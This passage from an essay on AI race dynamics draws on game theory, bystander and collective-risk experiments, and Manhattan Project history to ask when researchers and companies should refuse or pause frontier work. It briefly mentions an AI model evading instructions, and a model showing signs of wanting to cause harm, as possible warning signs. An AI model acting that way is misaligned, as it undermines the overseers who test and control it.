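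The replacement also has to leave other work, and someone else may then have to fill that gap. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. If Ana turns down a job and Ben leaves a safety institute to take it, the institute has to replace Ben, perhaps with someone who leaves a university. Working out what Ana's refusal achieved means adding up the effects of every move in the chain. Hardly anyone can do this, so the claim that "someone else would do it" is usually a guess.

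### Harm that people cause together

Sometimes one person's refusal would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes a difference to whether he dies. If people harm others only by making a difference, then neither shooter harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

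Parfit identified the people who do the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If five companies are about to train models that would each cause the same disaster, the smallest such group contains all five, so none can excuse itself by pointing to the other four. His principle doesn't cover what one of them could achieve by stopping alone. Someone who cares only about consequences may therefore reply that there is still no point in refusing, whatever we call the act.

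Consequences can favour refusing even when it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose a company would postpone a training run if at least 30 researchers refused to work on it, and one researcher thinks that any number of her colleagues from 0 to 99 is equally likely to refuse. By her estimate, there is a 1 per cent chance that exactly 29 others will refuse, and then her refusal would cause the postponement. If the good done by the postponement would be more than 100 times the harm done by her refusal, she should refuse. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended this reasoning about acts that seem to make no difference.

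Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objects that large organisations often have buffers that absorb small changes. If the researcher knows that no more than five colleagues have ever refused anything, her chance of being the thirtieth is close to zero, not 1 per cent. She might do better to circulate a pledge that takes effect only once 30 people have signed it, so that nobody has to lose her job without achieving anything.

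Avoiding complicity is a reason to refuse to take part even if refusing wouldn't change the outcome. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and almost none individually made a noticeable difference to the fire. He argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are accountable for it. On this view, an engineer who shares her company's aim of building a more capable model is accountable for what the company does to achieve it. But she is complicit only if the company is doing something wrong, and an engineer who thinks the risk is justified will deny that it is.

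Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider how bad the main wrong is, how much the contributor knew, how important her contribution was or might have been, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think complicity can be right. Aid organisations had to decide whether to accept it in camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where some of the killers controlled food distribution. Feeding the refugees also helped the killers, but leaving would have abandoned people who needed aid.

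### Safety work inside a frontier company

A safety researcher at a frontier company can be in a similar position. She doesn't want the company to take reckless risks, but her work may help it take them.

The best argument for joining is that some safety work is hard to do anywhere else. Only a company's own staff can protect its models from theft or write its rules for releasing them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that many kinds of safety research need direct access to the newest models, and that insiders learn how companies really develop them. A careful company may also influence its competitors. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), Anthropic's 2023 policy tying safety measures to its models' capabilities seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

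The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted this argument when he moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to Anthropic, though he is as worried as many of the company's critics. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that technology of the kind Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try. He joined because he thought that he could help design Claude's character, and that the world was probably better with Anthropic in it.

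Carlsmith also thinks that someone can rightly work for a company that does more harm than good. An employee normally strengthens whatever her employer does, so at such a company she should expect to do harm, but her own work may be an exception. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not joining Anthropic.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against taking any job at a frontier company. One reason is that safety research often makes models easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, helped researchers to control language models and also made chatbots marketable. The post also doubts that a new employee could be an effective whistleblower, because companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance,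 and there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders. Finally, the post argues that many safety-minded people tried to steer OpenAI from within and ended up leaving.

Much of this dispute is about the size of the effects. If a year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, getting superintelligence a day sooner means losing a day of that work, which would have reduced the risk by about 0.03 per cent. If we ignore the benefits of getting superintelligence sooner, a safety researcher whose methods also speed up development by a day has to reduce the risk by more than that to do any good. Nobody can measure either effect well, and the researcher has a financial reason to be optimistic.

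Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* raised this last point with Carlsmith, asking why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe should own shares that could lose value as a result. He agreed the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for the time being. An Anthropic employee said his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

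80,000 Hours recommends, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to make it safe. This seems right both to people who think it is acceptable to join in because others will carry on anyway and to people who doubt that argument.

The rule allows jobs in security or testing, but excludes most jobs in research, engineering and marketing. 80,000 Hours also urges anyone who joins to be willing to leave if the work turns out to be harmful. This is easier for someone who has written down in advance what would make her leave and shown it to a friend outside the company.

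### A model of the race

A company that considers stopping has to ask what its competitors would do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
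- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from the extra chance is dse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk of d, so its expected loss is d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). That level, or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1, is a Nash equilibrium,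 meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With μ = 2 and an enmity of e = 1, two teams would take every precaution. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent. If their enmity fell to 0.5, that chance would drop to 20 per cent. Someone who thinks an authoritarian state's success would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1 towards that state, so such fears make a race more dangerous.

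Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability, a weak team cuts more corners because it needs to catch up. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It won't bother if this is worth no more than losing, s(1 − e), so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e and no higher. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

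| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

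This model doesn't show that companies should keep everything secret, because its teams choose once and can't negotiate or respond to one another. In newer work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The effect of sharing information also depends on what a company learns. News that a rival is close behind may frighten it into cutting corners, while proof that the rival has paused gives it a reason to pause too.

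Gan's own model estimates how much one company could achieve alone. In it, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe would destroy what all of them have. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. If they race, they go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. If all three follow a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, this takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down, but not to the pace the rule would set, and the risk falls much less.

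These figures illustrate a scenario rather than predict an outcome. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of competition to fit an assumed speed. The comparison between one company and all three is more informative than the numbers. It suggests that a lone pause can help a little but is a poor substitute for a common rule.

### Two games with different lessons

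People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Whether that is accurate depends on what a company would gain by racing alone. Suppose each of two companies gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a company that pauses alone gets 0.

| Company A's choice | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
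| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 3, A prefers to pause if B does. Let q be the probability that B pauses. On average, pausing is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so pausing is better when q is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each company only needs to be confident enough that the other will pause.

If racing alone is worth 5, the average value of racing is 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. That is more than 4q for every possible q, so A should race even if it is certain that B will pause. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone won't solve.

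An executive who believes a hurried superintelligence would probably kill everyone has little reason to value racing alone at 5, since she would die too. She may be in an assurance game and mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. But she might think her company would handle superintelligence much more safely than B would, or she might care more about winning.

Even in an assurance game, a joint pause can be hard to achieve. If there is a 40 per cent chance that B would race whatever A did, q is at most 60 per cent, so A should race. A joint pause becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. If each of four rivals would independently pause with probability 90 per cent, the chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just below two thirds. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for thinking that Anthropic need not shut down alone, since some competitors say they will go ahead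 regardless.

A regulator can change the game by fining every company that races. If the fine lowers a company's payoff by f, racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 5 − f and racing together is worth 2 − f. If f is between 1 and 2, the companies are in an assurance game, and if it is above 2, pausing is best whatever the other company does. An enforceable rule can therefore protect a careful company from a rival it doesn't trust.

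The payoffs leave out everyone who doesn't own or work for either company. If a catastrophe would also kill people outside both companies, the fact that racing is best for A doesn't show that A is morally permitted to race. Game theory predicts what self-interested companies will do, but a company can't justify racing by citing that prediction.

### When everyone means well

A dangerous project might go ahead because of misjudgement as well as competition. Suppose five companies are each considering a training method that would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for the world, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the method is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

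When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one.

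They propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to demand stronger evidence. In one version of their model, the value of a project and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if she estimates the project's value at more than 0.54, and if four are able to act, each should require at least 1. Another way is to vote. If the five companies followed the majority, a mistaken decision to go ahead would require three of them to make the same mistake, which has a chance of under 1 per cent.

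These calculations assume that the companies' mistakes are independent. Frontier companies hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so they may all miss the same danger. If their errors always coincided, the chance that someone went ahead would be 10 per cent, but a vote wouldn't reduce it.

A vote among frontier companies would also leave out people who chose not to build frontier models because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that restricting a vote to those able to act can favour optimists in this way, and that people affected by the project may also have a claim to vote. This is a reason to give the decision to a public body.

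The curse can also prevent a pause. If a joint pause requires all five companies to agree, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, the pause fails 41 per cent of the time. If only four of the five had to agree, it would fail about 8 per cent of the time, though those four would then have to deal with any company that refused.

Critics worry that conformity would silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have disapproved. They admit that history may seem to favour such mavericks, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were often too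 deferential for other reasons.

For AI, the argument for conformity is much stronger against acts that leave others unable to decide than against acts that leave them able to. A company that starts a dangerous training run, or publishes a model that anyone can copy, takes away other people's chance to judge the danger. A researcher who tells a regulator about a failed test gives more people that chance.

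### When competition is an excuse

A butcher who sells spoiled meat because the shop next door does so has no excuse, even if his customers would otherwise have bought it there. Frontier companies would like to be excused the way we excuse a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint, but their fear of losing customers or investors is more like the butcher's.

Competition can excuse a company for continuing dangerous work if three conditions hold: its rivals would create at least as much danger just as soon, stopping would not persuade anyone else to stop or to pass a law, and the company has seriously tried to change both of these facts. If its rivals are six months behind, the first condition fails, because a pause would gain up to six months for safety work.

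The second condition is the hardest to judge. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was asked when he would pause if he ran an AI company. Speaking for himself, he said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. He said that announcing one might persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. He is right that their response matters, but a company that profits from carrying on shouldn't be the only one to judge what it would be.

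More often, competition reduces a company's blame without removing it. A company that would lose half its revenue by waiting deserves less blame for not waiting than one that would lose a week's sales, but imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it may still be wrong. Competition is no excuse for hiding a failed test or leaving a model unprotected against thieves, since a rival's dishonesty doesn't make either necessary. It is also a weaker excuse for a company that chose to enter the race knowing what the pressure would be like.

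A company that excuses itself by saying it would pause if its rivals did has a duty to offer to do so. The offer has to specify what counts as a pause, when it would begin and who would check. If the rivals refuse, the company has lost almost nothing, and if they accept, each gets 4 instead of 2. A company that refuses to make or consider such an offer gives everyone a reason to doubt that competition is what keeps it from pausing.

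Conditional offers can't restrain a rival that would cheat or race regardless, so companies also need a rule with penalties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that without outside constraints, those most responsible for addressing the risks have structural reasons not to do so. A company that cites these pressures should therefore support a rule that would relieve them for everyone. If it lobbies against every such rule, it helps maintain the pressures it uses as an excuse.

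## Experiments on groups that face a shared danger

People are often more generous than game theorists assume, and sometimes slower to act. Psychologists and economists have studied this by putting volunteers into groups, exposing each group to a shared danger, and recording who did something about it.

### Whether other witnesses make people slower to act

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the New York Times reported that at least 38 people had watched from their homes and that none had helped. Later researchers questioned this account, but it led to a well-known psychology experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed that the witnesses failed to act because there were so many of them. Each could feel less responsible, expect less of the blame, and suppose that someone else had already called the police.

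To test this, they invited students at New York University to discuss their personal problems over an intercom from separate rooms. The other voices each student heard were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Each student believed either that she alone could hear him or that one or four others could too. She couldn't ask them what they were doing because only his microphone was on.

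| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported before his voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| Her and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Her and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the paper's formula for the chance that at least one of n witnesses reports, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which assumes that each witness reports independently with probability P. By the time his voice cut out, the victim would have been about equally likely to get help however many people were listening, but with more listeners the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, while none of those who thought four others were listening had.

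Engineers who have all seen the same failed safety test are in a similar position if each can only guess whether a colleague has reported it. Someone will probably report it eventually, but the delay could matter if the company is about to start a training run. Good intentions may not help much. The students who did nothing often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and personality tests didn't predict who would act. Those who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them, so a researcher's confidence that she would speak up is weak evidence that she would.

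Many later experiments agree with this small one. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the bystanders weren't strangers.

The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly than a less dangerous one. Signs of danger from AI are often ambiguous.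 For example, one engineer may see a model evading instructions where another sees a badly designed test. The presence of colleagues is likely to matter most in such cases.

Experiments like these usually have only a few bystanders, and the experimenters have often told some of them to do nothing. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, instead examined 219 street-camera recordings of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10 per cent. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

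The recordings can't show whether each bystander would have been more likely to help alone. Philpot and colleagues also counted attempts to calm a conflict, whether or not they worked. Still, the recordings suggest that a crowd can do well when one or two volunteers are enough, as they are for reporting a failed test. A joint pause is harder because it may need every company to take part.

### Paying to avert a common loss

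Economists use collective-risk games to study dangers that a group can avert only if enough of its members pay. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

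| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

When the risk was 10 per cent, the students had good reason to keep their money, because a one-in-ten chance of losing it all was better than giving up half. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying because everyone would have gained from success, although the groups that failed came close. With only ten groups, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent.

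In this game, paying is worthwhile for a player when the share of her money she gives up is smaller than the risk it removes. The result at 10 per cent therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a 10 per cent risk from superintelligence. A joint pause that cost each company 2 per cent of its value and removed a 10 per cent risk of losing everything would be worthwhile for all of them. But a company that put the risk at 1 per cent would refuse, so disagreement about the risk could prevent the pause even if every company calculated correctly.

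Groups do better when their members can communicate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version of the game in which a computer made three players give the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three give nothing. The players who had kept their money went on giving less than the others. When players could announce how much they meant to give, groups succeeded much more often, because the richer players offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, though it didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders.

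### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in those games knew exactly how much money they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten, with these rules:

- Each player can buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive chips at €1 each.
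- Each chip that anyone buys pays every player €0.05.
- If the group buys fewer chips than a certain threshold, every player loses €15.
- Before buying, players propose a target for the group and pledge an amount of their own, but neither is binding.

When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and the average group bought 151. In another version, a spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had bought their chips, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. The average group then bought 77 chips, and all ten groups suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the threshold was 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

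This is because an uncertain threshold makes each person's contribution less decisive. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. The tenth player can complete the total by buying 15 chips for €6. If she doesn't, she loses €15, so she has a selfish reason to pay.

Now suppose the players know only that the threshold is between 100 and 200, and the group has already bought 100 chips, the most it can reach with cheap ones. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the ordinary return of €0.05, she gains €0.20. Since the chip costs €1, she is better off not buying it. But each of the ten players gains €0.20 from the chip, so it is worth €2 to the group. If everyone bought every chip, each player would end up €14 richer than if nobody bought any. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns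 an assurance game, in which each player is willing to pay if the others will, into a prisoner's dilemma.

The same calculation shows how precise the players' knowledge has to be. In a 2014 experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, Barrett and Dannenberg used the same prices and loss but narrowed the range. The table shows their results alongside the value of one more chip inside the range.

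| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |

An expensive chip is worth its price only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. No group avoided disaster when the range was wider than that, even though players were less selfish than the theory predicts. Many bought all ten cheap chips, when a purely self-interested player would have bought none.

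Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. In the 2012 experiment, 98 per cent of players who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the difference to incentives, since a player who knows the threshold can see that the others have a strong reason to keep their word. A company's promise to put safety first may be sincere and still be hard to rely on if nobody can say how much safety is enough.

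The effect is weaker when people play repeatedly. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with everyone's contributions visible. Groups that knew they needed $120 gave $119 on average. Groups that knew only that they needed something between $0 and $240 gave $101 on average. The average chance of avoiding disaster fell from 90 to 42 per cent, but this exaggerates the loss of cooperation, because a group facing the uncertain threshold had only a 50 per cent chance even if it gave exactly $120.

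Halfway through, some of the groups received a warning that the amount they needed was between $108 and $132. They gave $124 on average, which raised their chance of avoiding disaster to 61 per cent, though with only ten groups this improvement could have been luck. A vaguer warning, that they needed between $84 and $156, didn't help. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 ($22 a player over the whole game) that would have made them safe.

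### A danger without a date

Nobody knows which AI model will be the first that its makers can't control, or when someone will train it. The first unknown resembles an uncertain threshold. Suppose a company's directors believe that one of the next 20 generations of models will be disastrous, with each equally likely. The next generation then carries a 5 per cent risk, which falls on everyone, while the company keeps the profits. The directors might accept that risk, although they would stop if they knew the next generation was the disastrous one. Their rivals can reason the same way, so the industry could keep taking steps that no company would take if it knew where the danger began.

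An unknown date may have a different effect. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* describes an experiment with Milinski's rules and a 90 per cent risk, in which some groups had ten rounds to reach the target and others didn't know how many rounds they would have. The paper reports that the players who didn't know gave more at the start, though their total contributions were more unequal. Mild uncertainty about the deadline didn't significantly reduce the groups' success. Giving early makes sense, because a player who might run out of time can't count on making up a shortfall later. But some of these players knew that the game would last at least eight rounds, and nobody has such a guarantee about superintelligence.

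When researchers can't locate the threshold, the people at risk can set a limit of their own and punish anyone who exceeds it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a climate treaty. A treaty on AI could similarly ban training runs above a stated size and penalise companies that exceed it. Every company would then know what it would be penalised for, even if nobody knew what would cause a disaster. Intermediate targets may also help. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups that also had to reach a target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

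### From students to companies and states

Players in a collective-risk game all accept that the danger exists and hear the same odds, whereas AI companies and governments disagree about both. A player who contributes nothing can keep only the money she was given, while a company that carries on alone might win an enormous market. Players who fail lose small sums, and nobody outside the group suffers. Participants in the study by Hurlstone and colleagues took home $20.15 on average, including $10 for turning up. People might be more careful if lives were at stake, or more reckless if they could become very rich.

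Companies and states also make decisions differently from students. A board can hire experts and take weeks to decide, but it answers to investors, and a government may lose an election halfway through a long programme. Students in the seizure experiment only had to walk down a corridor, so their behaviour can't show whether a safety team would stay alert through five years of false alarms, or whether a state would keep paying for inspections after a decade without problems.

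Some of these differences can make cooperation easier. Companies, unlike the players, can sign contracts, admit inspectors and ask legislators for binding rules. The games are better evidence about incentives than about how often real negotiations would succeed.

### Whether the word "emergency" helps

People who want companies and governments to act on AI often call the situation an emergency or a crisis. Apart from any moral objections, these words may not have the intended effect. Researchers have mostly tested this on climate change, because some news organisations began to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" to "climate change" in 2019.

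In an experiment published in 2021, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart randomly varied which of these terms American readers saw in news about the climate. The choice of term made no difference to readers' engagement with the issue, though they found some evidence that "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after asking 5,137 Americans about one of five terms each. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" produced no more concern or willingness to act than the more familiar "climate change" and "global warming".

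Frightening content can have more effect than a single word, but the effect depends on what people are then asked to do. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information on social media the most. None of the 11 persuaded people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced their effort. Evidence about what people share online is therefore not a reliable guide to what would persuade an engineer to risk her job or a voter to spend her evenings campaigning.

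Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments, which found that warnings of AI catastrophe didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, also tested whether those warnings work. In three experiments with 10,800 participants altogether, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Just after reading headlines about catastrophe, people were more concerned about it, though they still worried more about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, so their results don't show whether adding the word "emergency" to the same warning would change anything.

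*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined how audiences change their minds when they hear structured arguments about these risks. Its data come from attendees who answered questions before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. They were probably more interested in the subject than most people. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening among people who take them seriously.

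A better test of emergency language would randomly assign people to read the same warning with or without the word "emergency", attributed to either a company head or an independent scientist. Researchers would then count how many had written to their representative a month later. If the word raised the proportion who wrote from 10 to 12 per cent, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

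## How earlier scientists acted before dangerous technologies

Some scientists have faced the possibility that their own research could kill millions of strangers. Experiments with students playing for €40 can't show how people act in that situation, but these scientists' letters and reports record what they thought their obligations were. People who argue about AI most often cite the cases of the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and edited human embryos.

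### Leaving the Manhattan Project

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so he asked to leave.

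Security officers produced a thick dossier that portrayed Joseph Rotblat as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that it was false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

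Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour, and there is no evidence that doing so delayed the bomb. His departure might have led colleagues to ask whether they should leave too, but the ban on discussing his reasons prevented that. Permission to explain why a researcher is resigning over a danger may matter more than the resignation itself.

Rotblat also asked why other scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Germany stayed after that fear had gone. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right, and planned to debate the bomb's use after the first test. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to worry about its future when peace came. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most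 of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide. Forty years later, he couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, described the same curiosity at his 1954 security clearance hearing. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was discussing the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed in 1949 and stopped opposing after other physicists found a much better design. Scientists can resist this attraction, as Rotblat did when he left while the problem was still unsolved, though people sometimes quote Oppenheimer's remark as if it were a law of scientific behaviour.

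### The warnings from Chicago

Most scientists who objected to using the bomb did so much later than Rotblat. In the spring of 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, advised President Truman on the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested at the committee's 31 May meeting that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The committee rejected this because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) dates the committee's decision in favor of using the bomb without warning to 1 June. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory formed their own committee, under the physicist James Franck, only after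 they heard of this decision.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they thought they had a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but Franck and his colleagues thought nuclear weapons were too dangerous for that. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

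The Franck Report's argument against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan was meant to persuade readers whether or not they expected countries to agree to control nuclear weapons. If countries could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust they needed. If they couldn't, the report argued, an arms race would begin as soon as America revealed the bomb, so America should delay revealing it and use the time to extend its lead. In that case, even a demonstration might be a mistake. But the report acknowledged that if the public wouldn't fund further work without seeing the bomb, America could lose its lead by waiting.

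The Franck Committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Industrialists had given the Interim Committee a similar estimate of three to ten years. The committees therefore disagreed less about the forecast than about how much weight to give it against ending the war sooner.

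On 16 June the scientific advisers to the government's Interim Committee, Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, submitted *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Franck's group had made a similar disclaimer, and neither group's expertise in physics settled what to do.

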